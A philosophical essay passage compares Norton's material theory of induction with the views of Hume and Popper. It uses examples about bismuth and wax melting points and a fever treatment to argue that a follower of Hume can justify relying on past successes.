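Norton proposes that no single rule makes inductions good. In a 2003 paper he compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91 degrees because some do. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because bismuth is an element, whose samples generally share their physical properties, while "wax" names many different mixtures. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* he says that facts peculiar to each subject decide which inductions are good, and that we can't combine good inductions into one universal system.

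This fills a gap in Hume's account by explaining why we generalise about bismuth but not about wax or birthdays. It also weakens Popper's regress, in which one principle of induction supports another without end. Norton calls such a regress "fanciful" in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, because even one or two steps of it are strained and unrealistic. A chemist who wants to defend her inference about bismuth will point to what she knows about elements rather than to a higher principle.

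But she learned about elements by induction from the samples that chemists have tested, and that induction depends on further facts. Norton thinks this series ends harmlessly, but it is hard to see where it could, since a fact that supports a conclusion about untested samples must go beyond the tested ones. Peter Achinstein and John Worrall also doubt that he can do without general rules altogether. His view is still compatible with Hume's. People learn from experience that some kinds of thing are more uniform than others, and they can learn this by using Hume's rules for separating the circumstances that matter from those that don't.

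### Is custom only another guess?

Popper's best reply to this is that custom has no special authority. He held that our inborn expectations may be false. If so, an inborn habit is only a guess that we have survived acting on so far. Calling it natural doesn't make it any more likely to be true, and treating it as a guess makes us more likely to look for errors in it.

Hume could accept nearly all of this, since he grants that custom may deceive us. In the *Treatise* he tells us to vary the circumstances of an experiment to find out which of them matter. He and Popper disagree about what we learn when an expectation survives a test.

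Suppose one treatment for a dangerous fever has cured 900 of the last 1,000 patients, and a chemist thought of another this morning. Nobody has refuted the theory that the new treatment cures most patients. Popper would choose the old one because it has stood up to tests, but as Salmon's dilemma showed, he can't say that the 900 cures make it more likely to help the next patient. Hume can say this, and the doctor would surely tell the family the same. He can also say that the doctor should test the new treatment cautiously, because untried remedies have usually turned out to be useless.

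Popper would answer that Hume has no argument for thinking the 900 cures support anything. That is true, and the later philosophers don't quite supply one either. But Popper also has to accept some things without argument, including the observation reports that refute theories and the rule that scientists may ignore an effect nobody can reproduce. A follower of Hume assumes that past experience bears on the unobserved, and can then explain why we should trust those reports, why an effect nobody can reproduce was probably a mistake, and why the patient should have the old treatment.

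Popper's story about Adler, whose theory fitted every possible case, is a fair warning to anyone who relies on experience. A follower of Hume can heed it by insisting that a case supports a theory only if it might have counted against the theory. Popper can't borrow from Hume so easily, because if he allows the 900 cures to count in favour of the next one, he has accepted induction.
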